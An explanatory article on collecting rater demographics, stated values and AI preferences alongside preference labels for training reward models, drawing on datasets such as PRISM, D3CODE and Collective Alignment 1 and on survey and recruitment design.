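# Recording rater attributes and stated values alongside preference labels

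## Preference labels and the people who give them

A preference label records that a person judged one AI response better than another to the same prompt. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these labels and train their models on them, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like more. The people who give the labels are called raters (also annotators or labellers).

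Most preference datasets include the prompt, the responses and the rater's choice, but nothing about the rater. A few also include a rater profile, with facts such as age and country, what the rater says they value, and what they say they want from an AI system. Profiles lengthen the survey, cost money and create a privacy risk, so a developer needs some idea of their benefits.

### From a choice to a score

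*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training method of that name (RLHF), describes the usual way of collecting labels. The rater sees two responses and marks a scale that runs from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". The scale typically has five points; some early work used eight, and an even number leaves no room for a tie. Other developers ask for a rating of each response alone, say from 1 to 5, and then pair the top-rated response with a lower-rated one. Training then commonly reduces the answer to a single bit that records which response was preferred.

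A preference label is relative, so when both responses are wrong, it only marks the less bad one. Most raters for the most popular models are paid professionals who work from written instructions. Lambert lists as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values when they choose.

A reward model turns the choices into scores. It is usually a language model with one small extra layer at the end, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward. Training it requires some link between rewards and choices. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

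P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. The predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

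For each pair in the dataset, the reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses, and the formula gives the probability of the rater's actual choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong choice and near zero when it confidently predicts the right one. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, which raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's. The developer then trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training favours high scores while a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.

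Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It puts the chatbot's probabilities for the two responses, each measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

In the formula, the reward depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the rater, so the method treats all the labels as if one slightly inconsistent person had given them.

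### What pooling hides

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 60 prefer A. The loss is lowest when the formula gives exactly 60 per cent, which happens when A's reward exceeds B's by a modest margin of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Now suppose the raters come from two groups of 50.

| | Raters | Prefer A | Share | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 50 | 45 | 90% | 2.20 |
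| Group Y | 50 | 15 | 30% | −0.85 |
| Pooled | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.41 |

Group X strongly favours A and group Y favours B. The pooled figure is the chance that a rater drawn at random from this particular pool picks A. It describes neither group, and it differs from their unweighted average, which is about 0.67. A developer would be wrong to read it as a fact about people in general, because a different mix of X and Y would have given a different number.

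Collecting more anonymous labels does not help. A pool in which 30 of the 50 raters in each group prefer A also yields 60 votes to 40, and there the average difference really is 0.41. Anonymous labels look the same for both pools. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that no method can learn the average reward across different types of user from anonymous labels. They also show that they can correct part of DPO's error if each label comes with a second label from the same rater. This requires only an identifier that links each rater's labels, not personal facts about the rater.

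With three or more responses, the pooled score becomes harder to interpret. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to the alternatives. The paper's hypothetical example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their pooled labels teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

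The winner of a Borda count can also lose a head-to-head vote against some other response, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. It can also be a response that hardly anyone wants much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Medium wins, although long and short summaries both have a higher average reward. In another of their examples, raising one response's share of the comparisons from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two responses, even with unlimited data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that pooling "does not recover a neutral 'human preference'".

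These cases are constructed, but raters also disagree often in real preference data. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), an essay on variation in human labels, cites an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. More than 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to plain error.

A single model for everyone can still be reasonable. Shirali and colleagues accept that it may be preferable where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and a developer often cannot tell which type of user is typing. But training a single model still combines people's preferences by some rule, and without information about the raters, the developer cannot check how that rule affected different people.

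### What a profile contains

Four kinds of information are easy to confuse, and the PRISM dataset has examples of all of them. Its 1,500 raters filled in a survey, then talked to chatbots and scored the responses. Some of the terms for these kinds of information come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024).

- A rater attribute is a recorded fact about the rater, such as country of birth.
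- A stated value is something the rater says matters to them in life, such as honesty or hard work.
- A stated preference is what the rater says, outside any conversation, that they want from an AI system. An example is how strongly they agree that a language model should produce factual responses.
- A contextual preference is what the rater does with particular responses in view, such as scoring one of four answers near the top of a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

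A rater's profile consists of their attributes, stated values and stated preferences. It ought to help explain their contextual preferences, which are the labels they give. The labels can conflict with the profile. For example, someone may say that facts matter most and then pick the warmer of two answers.

Attributes are easy to collect and to compare with a census, but they can be poor stand-ins for opinions. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 American raters judge 15 short posts and complete several attitude scales. For the anti-Black posts, raters' judgements of how racist the posts were had a correlation of −0.57 with their scores on a scale of racist beliefs and −0.44 with conservative politics. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, though Black raters found them somewhat more offensive.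 Only 13 per cent of the raters were Black, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and it concerned offensive language rather than chatbot responses. Still, the results are a fair reason to record raters' opinions as well as their attributes.

### Four uses of a profile

The simplest use of recorded rater attributes is to check who was asked and whose judgements the final labels reflect. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, did this for a dataset of 1,481 raters who had judged whether texts were positive or negative. They measured each rater's agreement with the majority label on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. White raters averaged 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a small but statistically significant gap. Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference.

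A profile also lets a developer reweight the pool. Suppose that group Y in the invented example makes up 80 per cent of the people who will use the product. The developer can count Y's labels more heavily, a standard correction in survey research called poststratification. The share preferring A then falls to 42 per cent and the reward difference to about −0.32, so B now has the higher reward from the same 100 labels. The correction works only for recorded attributes, and it assumes that the 50 raters from Y resemble the rest of Y.

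Conditioning a reward model on the rater means giving it the rater's profile along with the prompt and response. The model can then score A 2.20 above the other response for a rater from X and 0.85 below it for a rater from Y. The gain depends on how well the profile separates people who choose differently, so it is small if raters disagree as much within groups as between them.

The last use is documentation, which tells later users of a dataset whose judgements they are building on. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge dataset creators to release each rater's labels separately, describe how they recruited and selected raters, and include demographic information where they can do so responsibly. Developers of large models have mostly not done this. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that major developers virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022, and Lambert writes that, as of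 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

These uses need different amounts of data. Basic documentation needs only totals for the whole rater pool. Reweighting needs a few attributes for each label, preferably ones that a census also counts. A conditioned model needs a full rater profile for every label, which is also the most revealing data to store.

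### How disagreement came to count as information

For decades, people who built language datasets wanted one correct label per item and treated disagreement as a fault to remove, usually by majority vote. Researchers on offensive language were among the first to find that this didn't work. According to Prabhakaran and colleagues, Waseem showed in 2016 that feminist and anti-racist activists disagreed systematically with crowd workers about what counts as hate speech. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) added the technical objection that majority voting can mark one sentence as hateful and a very similar one as harmless, even when each rater is consistent. It proposed a model that predicts each rater's labels separately.

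*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared pools of raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ with control pools, and found that the specialised and control pools rated comments differently in several cases. Models trained on a smaller set of labels from the specialised pools could outperform models trained on a larger set from randomly assigned raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to chatbot safety.

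Preference datasets were slower to change. Kirk and colleagues believed in 2024 that PRISM was the first to link preference ratings to detailed survey responses. HelpSteer2 at first gave only average scores, and a later update added the individual raters' scores. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that current annotation practice still treats disagreement between raters as noise. They are critics of that practice, but their description fits the major public preference datasets, which, according to Xu and colleagues, have either one rater per item or one merged label.

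### The questions a builder faces

Building a dataset with rater profiles involves decisions in a fairly fixed order, because each one limits the next. The builder first chooses which attributes, values and preferences the questionnaire will cover, since no later step can recover an answer nobody asked for. The builder then decides whom to recruit and how many from each group. Once the answers arrive, the builder checks whether they describe the raters accurately and whether the groups label differently by more than chance would produce. The next step is to test whether a profile helps predict the choices of raters outside the training data, and whether a reward model trained with profiles beats one trained on labels alone. The data's release comes last, but the builder needs to work out who could identify the raters from it before asking the first rater for consent.

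## Choosing what to ask raters about themselves

A useful profile question separates raters who would choose differently between the same two responses. Many interesting and easy questions don't do this because nearly everyone answers them the same way. Builders can choose from six main kinds of question: demographics, attitudes to the subject of the labels, general value questionnaires, free-text values, stated preferences about AI behaviour, and experience with AI.

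PRISM's survey covers four of the six, leaving out value questionnaires and scales for attitudes to particular subjects. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries judge how offensive social-media comments were and then answer a value questionnaire about morality. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a third survey, of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, whose data became the dataset Collective Alignment 1.

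Raters' patience and privacy usually limit what a study can ask about them more than money does. Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's raters £9 an hour, so one more minute of questions would have cost about £225 across all 1,500 of them.

### Experience with AI

People new to chatbots may be impressed by a fluent answer that a daily user finds ordinary, so it makes sense to record raters' experience with them. PRISM's raters received a short explanation of language models and then reported how familiar they were with them. Sixty-one per cent answered "somewhat", 28 per cent "very" and 10 per cent "not at all". Raters also reported any direct use, through a chat window such as ChatGPT's, and any indirect use, through a product with a language model built in. Only the 84 per cent who reported either kind were asked how often they used these systems and why. Seven per cent of all raters used them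 every day and 21 per cent every week. Among users, the most common purposes were getting an overview of a topic (49 per cent), professional work (37 per cent), creative writing (31 per cent) and programming help (27 per cent).

These questions take little time to answer and are hardly sensitive, but they are easy to word badly. Twelve per cent of raters weren't sure whether they had used a language model indirectly, understandably, since products don't always disclose it. The published answer options for frequency go from less than once a year to once a month, which leaves no option for someone who uses a chatbot every few months. When asked about other uses, some raters mentioned online research studies, but Kirk and colleagues could not tell whether these people had used AI to answer surveys or had only taken part in surveys about AI.

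The answers also go out of date. PRISM's raters filled in the survey in November and December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, and "very familiar" meant something different then. Answers about specific tasks probably go out of date more slowly than self-ratings.

### Stated preferences about AI behaviour

PRISM collected stated preferences in two forms, the first of which was free text. Raters imagined instructing an AI system and wrote, in two to five sentences, the principles it should follow in every task and anything they did not want to see. Kirk and colleagues call this text a constitution, by analogy with the written principles that some developers use in training. Half of the raters wrote 40 words or fewer, though one wrote 1,655.

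The most frequent adjective in these texts was "factual", with 221 uses, followed by "accurate" with 113 and "human" with 106. Counting words is not enough, because a count of "human" doesn't show whether raters wanted the AI to be more or less human. One rater wanted an AI without "any human like emotion", and another did not want it to pretend to be human, while people elsewhere in the survey asked for a system that sounds more human. A person or a model has to read the free text before an analyst can use it as a variable.

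The second form was a set of sliders. Each slider showed a statement about the importance of one trait, such as factuality, and ran from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". The software recorded the position as a number from 0 to 100 but did not show it to the rater. Seeing the number can lead people to choose round figures or copy their previous answer.

For factuality, fluency and helpfulness, the average answers were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations (a measure of spread around the average) of 14 to 16. Raters disagreed far more about whether an AI system should reflect their own values or culture, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. Those answers roughly followed a bell curve, so about two raters in three fell between 28 and 80.

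The high averages are somewhat useful to a developer writing a default policy, because they confirm that most people want accurate, readable answers, but they do little to distinguish raters. If two people both rate factuality at 88, that score can't explain why they chose different responses.

Raters differ in their answers to the value alignment slider, but it measures how much they want their values reflected, not what those values are. A devout Catholic and a committed atheist could both answer 90 and still disagree about most responses on abortion. So the slider is most useful alongside a question about the values themselves.

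A builder could avoid the bunching near the top by making raters choose between desirable traits, either by ranking them or by saying whether they would give up some detail for a shorter answer. For the labels, Kirk and colleagues similarly thought in hindsight that it might have been wiser to make raters rank the chatbots' responses, or to collect both rankings and scores.

Sliders can also hide skipped questions. In the conversations that followed the survey, raters scored responses on a similar slider, and the scores clustered at both ends and at 50, its starting position. A 50 may therefore be a considered opinion or a skipped question. Software could remove this ambiguity by making raters touch the slider before they continue.

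PRISM also offered an "Other" box for traits the sliders missed, and 332 raters used it. Several of their requests conflict. One person wanted an AI sensitive to indigenous views, and another wanted one that would "reflect Western cultural norms". Some asked for an AI that would challenge their opinions. Others complained about censorship, which no slider covered. A pilot survey with an open box is a cheap way to find such gaps before the builder finalizes the list.

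After each conversation, raters saw most of the same traits again. They scored how well their favourite response had done on each trait and how much the trait had affected their choice. Because the traits repeat, researchers can compare raters' stated preferences with their contextual ones. This comparison works only if the builder writes both sets of questions together.

### Values in the rater's own words

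PRISM's survey also asked raters to describe their values, core beliefs or guiding principles in two to five sentences. Its examples were values they would teach their children or qualities they look for in friends. Raters often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy.

Free text lets raters mention things that no researcher would have listed and decide for themselves which parts of their identity matter. Kirk and colleagues wanted it for that reason, to balance the demographic checkboxes. But many answers name virtues that hardly anyone would reject. Two raters who write that they value honesty and respect may still prefer different chatbot responses about immigration. The question's examples probably encouraged such answers, since children and friends bring personal virtues to mind more readily than views on authority, religion or the state.

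Omissions are also hard to interpret. A rater who doesn't mention religion may be an atheist, or a believer who was thinking about family at the time. A questionnaire avoids this problem by asking every rater about the same statements.

Self-descriptions also carry a privacy risk, because a few specific sentences can identify a rater. PRISM told raters to leave out names and contact details, and published their descriptions. Collective Alignment 1 also had raters describe themselves in their own words, but omitted those descriptions from its public files to protect the raters. The files do include what each rater wrote about ideal AI behaviour. A builder who expects to withhold an answer should ask whether it is worth collecting, since outside researchers will never be able to use it.

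### General value questionnaires

D3CODE used the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists developed and tested in many cultures. It contains 36 statements and measures how much weight a person gives to each of six moral concerns, called foundations:

- care, or avoiding physical and emotional harm to others
- equality of treatment and outcome
- proportionality, or reward in line with merit or contribution
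- authority, or respect for legitimate leaders and tradition
- loyalty to one's own group
- purity, or avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination

Each foundation has six statements, which raters answer on a five-point scale. One of the care statements is that everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard. The standard score for a foundation is the average of its six answers, so a rater who answers 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 to the care statements has a care score of 24 / 6 = 4.0. Scoring all six foundations this way reduces 36 answers to six numbers between 1 and 5.

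Averaging discards some information. Someone who answers 4 to all six care statements also scores 4.0, although their answers differ from the first rater's on four of the six. A dataset that includes the 36 separate answers lets later researchers check whether one statement accounts for most of any link between a score and the preference labels.

Some people also agree with survey statements more readily than others. Suppose one rater scores 4.5 on care and 4.0 on every other foundation, while another scores 2.5 on care and 2.0 on the rest. Both rate care half a point above the other foundations, but the first rater's scores are all two points higher, which could reflect stronger moral conviction or a habit of ticking "agree". Davani and colleagues sorted their raters into six clusters by moral profile, and one cluster agreed most strongly with all six foundations, which fits either explanation.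 An analyst can subtract each rater's overall average from their scores to remove the effect of the habit, but this also removes any real difference in conviction.

Such a questionnaire is convenient for dataset builders because everyone answers the same statements and the results fit in six columns. But six averages reveal less about a person than a paragraph in their own words. The questionnaire also adds considerable work for raters. D3CODE's raters labelled 40 comments each, so it nearly doubled the number of items they had to answer.

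The questions also have to suit the labels. Whether a comment is offensive is partly a moral judgement, so it makes sense to measure raters' moral concerns. Those concerns are a less obvious choice when raters mostly decide between a long answer and a short one.

### Attitudes to the subject of the labels

Attitude scales are more specific. For example, Sap and colleagues gave a scale of racist beliefs to people who were judging posts for racism. A question so closely related to the label has the best chance of predicting it.

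These scales are predictive because they are narrow, but this also limits where a builder can use them. In PRISM, raters could talk about anything they liked. Kirk and colleagues found 22 topic clusters among the opening prompts, ranging from abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict to job searches and recipes, and 30 per cent of the prompts fitted none of them. Completing a scale for every subject would take longer than the labelling. Attitude questions therefore suit datasets on one subject, or those for which the builder picks the prompts and so knows their subjects in advance.

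Questions about raters' values can nearly duplicate the preference label. If a rater says that abortion is wrong and then prefers the response that argues against it, the first answer predicts the choice but does little to explain it. That is fine for a developer who only wants predictions, but less satisfying for a researcher who wants to know why groups disagree.

Political affiliation is a compromise that takes only one question, and the answer gives some information about a rater's views on many subjects. PRISM's survey does not include it, but Kirk and colleagues say future samples should take it into account, along with income. However, party names mean little outside their own country, and in some places people can't safely answer the question.

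### Demographics, fixed categories and refusals

PRISM's demographic questions covered age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence. Most offered a fixed list of answers. Fixed lists are quick and easy to match to a census, but they work badly for ethnicity and religion in a worldwide sample because no single list fits every country.

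Kirk and colleagues let raters describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words. The 1,500 raters gave 264 different answers for ethnicity and 137 for religion. The researchers sorted these answers into categories because an analysis needs larger groups, but the public data include the original answers.

The researchers first used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to categorise raters' written answers about ethnicity and religion, but found errors, such as raters who wrote "american" being classified as white. Two of the researchers then independently checked every answer, using the ethnicity that some raters had already given to Prolific, the recruitment platform, to help them. They agreed on 94 per cent of the ethnicity cases and 96 per cent of the religion cases, and settled the rest by discussion.

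Even careful sorting involves choices that affect the results. Some people identify with a religion culturally without believing in it, and the researchers counted anyone who mentioned a religion as a member. The simplest version of the religion variable puts 762 non-religious raters, 71 agnostics and 18 who called themselves spiritual into one group with no affiliation. Anyone who thinks belief matters more than belonging can re-sort the original answers, which a fixed list of options would not have allowed.

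Every rater could also decline to answer. The number of raters in the "Prefer not to say" category varied a good deal between questions.

| Question | Raters in "Prefer not to say" | Share of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 0.1% |
| Country of birth | 3 | 0.2% |
| Gender | 4 | 0.3% |
| Education | 9 | 0.6% |
| Employment | 23 | 1.5% |
| Marital status | 23 | 1.5% |
| Religion | 59 | 3.9% |
| Ethnicity | 86 | 5.7% |

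The 86 raters recorded as "Prefer not to say" for ethnicity include some who did answer, because the researchers also used that category when they could not classify an answer and had none from Prolific to fall back on. The count therefore doesn't by itself show that people are especially reluctant to state their ethnicity. The researchers treated unclear self-descriptions of gender the same way, though only three raters had written one. Separate codes for "declined" and "could not classify" would have distinguished the two groups with almost no extra work.

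The option to decline is still worth having, because without it people who don't want to answer must lie or leave, and either one damages the data more than a missing answer does.

Some questions are better left out. Davani and colleagues did not collect sexual orientation because they considered it too sensitive. They offered a non-binary option for gender, a box for self-description and a way to decline, but set recruitment quotas only for men and women because recording non-binary gender is not safe for raters in many countries. They also excluded categories that matter only in particular regions, such as caste, from their analysis. This made the regions easier to compare but may have hidden important divisions within a region.

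### Asking before or after the labelling

PRISM's raters filled in the survey before they talked to any chatbot. D3CODE gave its moral questionnaire after the labelling, and DICES also asked raters about themselves afterwards. Either order can introduce some distortion.

Surveying raters before they label can change the labels. Someone who has just written a paragraph about honesty may feel obliged to pick the franker response, which would make the profile look more predictive than it is. If the survey comes after the labelling, the labelling can change the survey answers. A rater who has just judged 40 comments, chosen partly because people disagree about how toxic they are, may agree more strongly that we should comfort those who suffer. Raters may also be tired by then and answer carelessly.

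In PRISM, 104 of the 1,500 raters completed the survey but never held a conversation, so their profiles have no labels. If the survey had come last, raters who dropped out early would have produced labels with no profile.

A reasonable rule is to time each question by what answering it could affect and what could affect the answer. Labelling will not change a rater's age or country of birth, so those questions can wait until the end, where they can't influence the labels. If the builder needs such facts for quotas, the recruitment platform often already has them. Questions about stated preferences for AI should come first, because a few conversations with a chatbot can easily change the answers.

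The best order is less clear for questions about values, so a builder could give half the raters each order and compare the results. Neither PRISM nor D3CODE did this, so we can't tell from either how much the order mattered. It would not have been difficult, since D3CODE already split its raters in half for another purpose, giving one half a definition of extremely offensive language and letting the other half rely on their own.

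### Answering for oneself or for everyone

Even a complete and honest profile doesn't show whether a rater chose the response they would want themselves or the one they think the assistant should give to users in general. For example, a rater who likes blunt answers might compare two responses to a user who asked a chatbot for an opinion on a business plan. Response A says that the plan will fail and explains why, while response B makes the same criticisms gently and starts with the plan's strengths. The rater would rather receive A, but thinks that an assistant used by millions of strangers, some of them fragile, should answer like B.

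| How the rater reads the task | Recorded profile | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Which would I want?" | Prefers blunt answers | A over B |
| "Which should a public assistant give?" | Prefers blunt answers | B over A |

The two labels contradict each other even though the rater has been consistent. Nothing in the rater's profile distinguishes the labels, and asking more about the rater's background would not help.

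The effect on a reward model can be large. Suppose 100 raters share this profile and this opinion, and the instructions don't specify whom they should answer for. If 80 answer for themselves and choose A, and the other 20 choose B, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A's reward above B's by ln(80/20), or 1.39. If only 30 answer for themselves, A's reward is 0.85 below B's. The raters' own preferences are the same in both cases. The reward model has learned how they read the instructions, and a developer might well mistake the result for disagreement about tone.

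PRISM's raters may have answered the survey and rated conversations from different standpoints. In the rating task, they were told that there were no right or wrong answers and that they should use their subjective judgement, which most people would probably take as an invitation to answer for themselves. The survey's importance sliders, however, concern what "an AI language model" should do, which sounds more like a question about AI systems in general. A rater could consistently support gentleness on the slider and reward bluntness in their own conversation. D3CODE's labels are similarly ambiguous because a comment can be offensive to the rater or to people in general, and the definition that half the raters saw does not settle which they should judge.

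The remedy is to attach the question to the label. Collective Alignment 1 did this by having people rank the same responses twice.

For that dataset, OpenAI wrote prompts on matters where the ideal behaviour may be subjective. Each prompt had four responses, three representing different realistic opinions on how to answer and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and could explain their choices in their native language. They also rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later developed these criteria into a separate resource in *CoVal*.

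Raters first ranked the four responses from most to least preferred, according to their own values and preferences. They then ranked the same responses by what would be best for the world overall. They wrote a reason for each ranking and marked any response they found unacceptable.

One of the prompts asks whether people should stop eating beef. Response A lists environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and leaves the decision to the individual. B stresses freedom of choice, C defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and D says people should give it up because cows suffer. Fourteen raters ranked these responses once for themselves and once for the world. Eight gave the same ranking both times, four only added or removed ties, and two reversed the order of at least one pair. One of those two ranked C first for themselves but last for the world, where they preferred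 A because it gave arguments without taking a side.

A single ranking would have misrepresented some of these people, though one prompt can't show how common such reversals are. Asking twice has weaknesses too. Two of the raters gave the same or nearly the same explanation for both rankings, perhaps because they saw no difference between the questions or wanted to finish. The personal ranking also always came first, so it could have influenced the second.

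In 41 per cent of all assessments, raters said they were "not at all likely" to ask a chatbot the question. Their personal rankings in those cases are partly hypothetical, and may already be judgements about what other people should hear.

Which ranking a developer should use depends on the decision. For a personalised assistant, the personal ranking would be the right one. OpenAI wanted to know whether the public agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had a model rank responses according to the Spec, compared the results with people's rankings by their own preference, and found agreement about 80 per cent of the time. But the Spec sets defaults for everyone, so the ranking for the world seems to fit OpenAI's question better. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, noting that its study captured individual preferences on specific prompts,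 which need not reflect wider social effects such as large-scale political persuasion.

The wording of the second question also matters. Asking which response is "best for the world" elicits a moral judgement about consequences. A builder could instead ask raters to predict which response most people would prefer, or ask which one a public assistant should give by default. The question about defaults is closest to the decision a developer has to make. The blunt rater might answer A to the prediction question, if they think most people share their taste, and still answer B to the question about defaults.

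Asking each rater to answer from two standpoints takes a lot of time. In Collective Alignment 1, the median time for one prompt was about 22 minutes, although that included the written reasons and the criteria. A quicker design assigns each rater one standpoint at random, states it in the instructions and stores it with every label. The builder can then compare the two groups' average choices, but can't see which individuals would have answered differently from the other standpoint. If even that is too much, asking raters after each label whom they had in mind would at least let the builder check whether they read the task in the same way.

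## Recruiting a representative pool of raters

Most builders want a "representative" pool of raters, but they use the word for three different aims, and a pool can do well on one and badly on the other two. The first is to match a population's proportions, so that a group that makes up 13 per cent of the public also makes up 13 per cent of the raters. The second is to have enough people in each group to compare the groups. The third is to include people whom studies usually miss, such as those who rarely go online.

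### Why the aims conflict

Suppose a builder can afford 300 raters, and a minority makes up 2 per cent of the population. A pool that matches the population would include 6 members of that minority. If 3 of the 6 prefer response A, the margin of error is about 40 points either way, so the true share of the minority who prefer it could be anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent. Recruiting 100 members of the minority without changing the proportions would take 5,000 raters.

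The builder could instead recruit 100 members of the minority and 200 other people, then give each minority rater less weight when estimating what the whole population prefers. The margins of error below are calculated at the 95 per cent confidence level for a preference that splits each group about evenly.

| Pool of 300 | Minority raters | Other raters | Margin for the minority | Margin for the population |
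|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the population | 6 | 294 | ±40 points | ±6 points |
| Minority boosted | 100 | 200 | ±10 points | ±7 points |

A builder can boost one small group with little loss, but three such groups would use up all 300 places. Combinations of attributes are even harder to cover. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, a census-matched sample of 300 should include 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. At that rate, a builder who wanted 50 of them would need about 18,000 raters. Builders who mainly want to compare groups therefore tend to give up on census proportions, as in DICES, which has balanced groups instead.

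Neither pool in the table ensures that people whom studies usually miss are included. All 100 minority raters could be graduates who take online surveys for extra money. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of the UK public, oversampled people with low digital skills, people on lower incomes, and Black and Asian people. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend that builders of preference data first define the target population, then set quotas for each group and recruit through several channels. Several channels are needed because quotas on a crowdwork platform can't reach people who have never joined it.

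A study with a large enough budget can match population proportions and compare groups using the same data. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the UK and US talk to two chatbots side by side and pick the better one. The researchers work for Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants. They recruited for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each. They then weighted the results to match the census, though the sample was still limited to Prolific users in two countries.

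Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls a pool diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if it roughly matches the population's make-up. Which quality should take priority depends on what the labels are for. If raters only apply the developer's judgement to more cases than its staff have time for, the pool needs neither. If the labels are evidence of what the public thinks, representativeness matters. If they are evidence of which responses cause harm, diversity matters more, because sometimes only the people exposed to a harm can foresee it. A safety team looking for overlooked harms might reasonably prefer 50 people from each of six groups to a sample that exactly matches the country's make-up.

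### How PRISM found its raters

Kirk and colleagues recruited all of PRISM's raters through Prolific, in 33 studies. Two of these recruited the large UK and US samples. The other 31 covered the rest of the world, and all but one were limited to a single country. Raters had to be fluent in English and live in the country where they were born, because the researchers did not want expatriates to represent local people. In the survey, 179 raters nevertheless reported different countries of birth and residence, and the researchers kept them.

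For the UK and US, the researchers used a Prolific service that fills quotas for age, gender and ethnicity based on a simplified census. Prolific offered it only in those two countries and required at least 300 people for each sample. The researchers planned for 300 in each country but ended up with 386 in the US and 341 in the UK, because cyberattacks interrupted some raters, whose places expired and went to other people before the original raters returned to finish.

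No such service existed elsewhere, and the number of eligible workers varied widely between countries. About 69 per cent of them lived in the US or UK, and all 6,584 in Africa were in South Africa. The researchers therefore set quotas by country to give each region similar representation, capped each country at 100 places, and balanced men and women in 25 of the studies. Portugal supplied 7 raters from 3,284 eligible workers, while New Zealand supplied 77 from 389.

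The researchers then compared their two "representative" samples with recent census figures. The UK sample was fairly close, but the US sample had too many White and middle-aged people, partly because the service matches each attribute separately. A pool of 300 can meet its quotas of 150 women and 90 people over 55 and still include only 10 women over 55.

Kirk and colleagues resampled each country's raters by combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to improve the match. This left 230 people in the US sample and 243 in the UK one, with every combination within about 7 percentage points of the census. Resampling could not fill groups that had no raters, such as Asian women aged 45 to 54. The UK sample still had too few people over 65, and the US sample had too many White people and too few in a combined category that was mostly Hispanic. Dropping raters also makes a sample smaller, and so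 more likely to be unusual in ways that nobody measured.

PRISM as a whole still leans towards White, Western, educated English speakers. Of its 1,500 raters, 65 per cent are White, 59 per cent have a degree, half are under 35, and only 31 people are Muslim. Almost half live in the US or UK. Nine were born in India and four in China, but none lived in either country when they took part. Community Alignment, a later preference dataset, did recruit in India. About 99 per cent of PRISM's text is in English, and all its raters were active internet users who had chosen a paid task on one platform.

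PRISM's pool of raters is still much broader than earlier ones. In an early Anthropic dataset, 28 people, all living in the US, supplied more than 80 per cent of the feedback. PRISM also records each rater's country, so users can remove or downsample the two large national samples.

### What matching on three attributes leaves out

A quota controls only the attributes it covers. If graduates are more willing than other people to take online surveys, a pool can meet every age, gender and ethnicity quota and still have too many graduates.

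In 2024 the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, ran its survey of attitudes to AI on a nationally representative sample and a Prolific sample. The Prolific sample matched the census closely on age and sex and roughly on ethnicity and region, which is about what PRISM's quotas aim for. But its members were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. They also saw less risk in AI and expressed less moral concern for AI systems. These two differences remained after the researchers controlled for demographics, so reweighting the Prolific sample by the same demographics would probably not have removed them.

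GESIS (2025), Germany's social science institute, found a similar problem in 2023 data from a panel whose members it had recruited in several ways. The answers about ChatGPT use and attitudes to AI depended on which sample it used.

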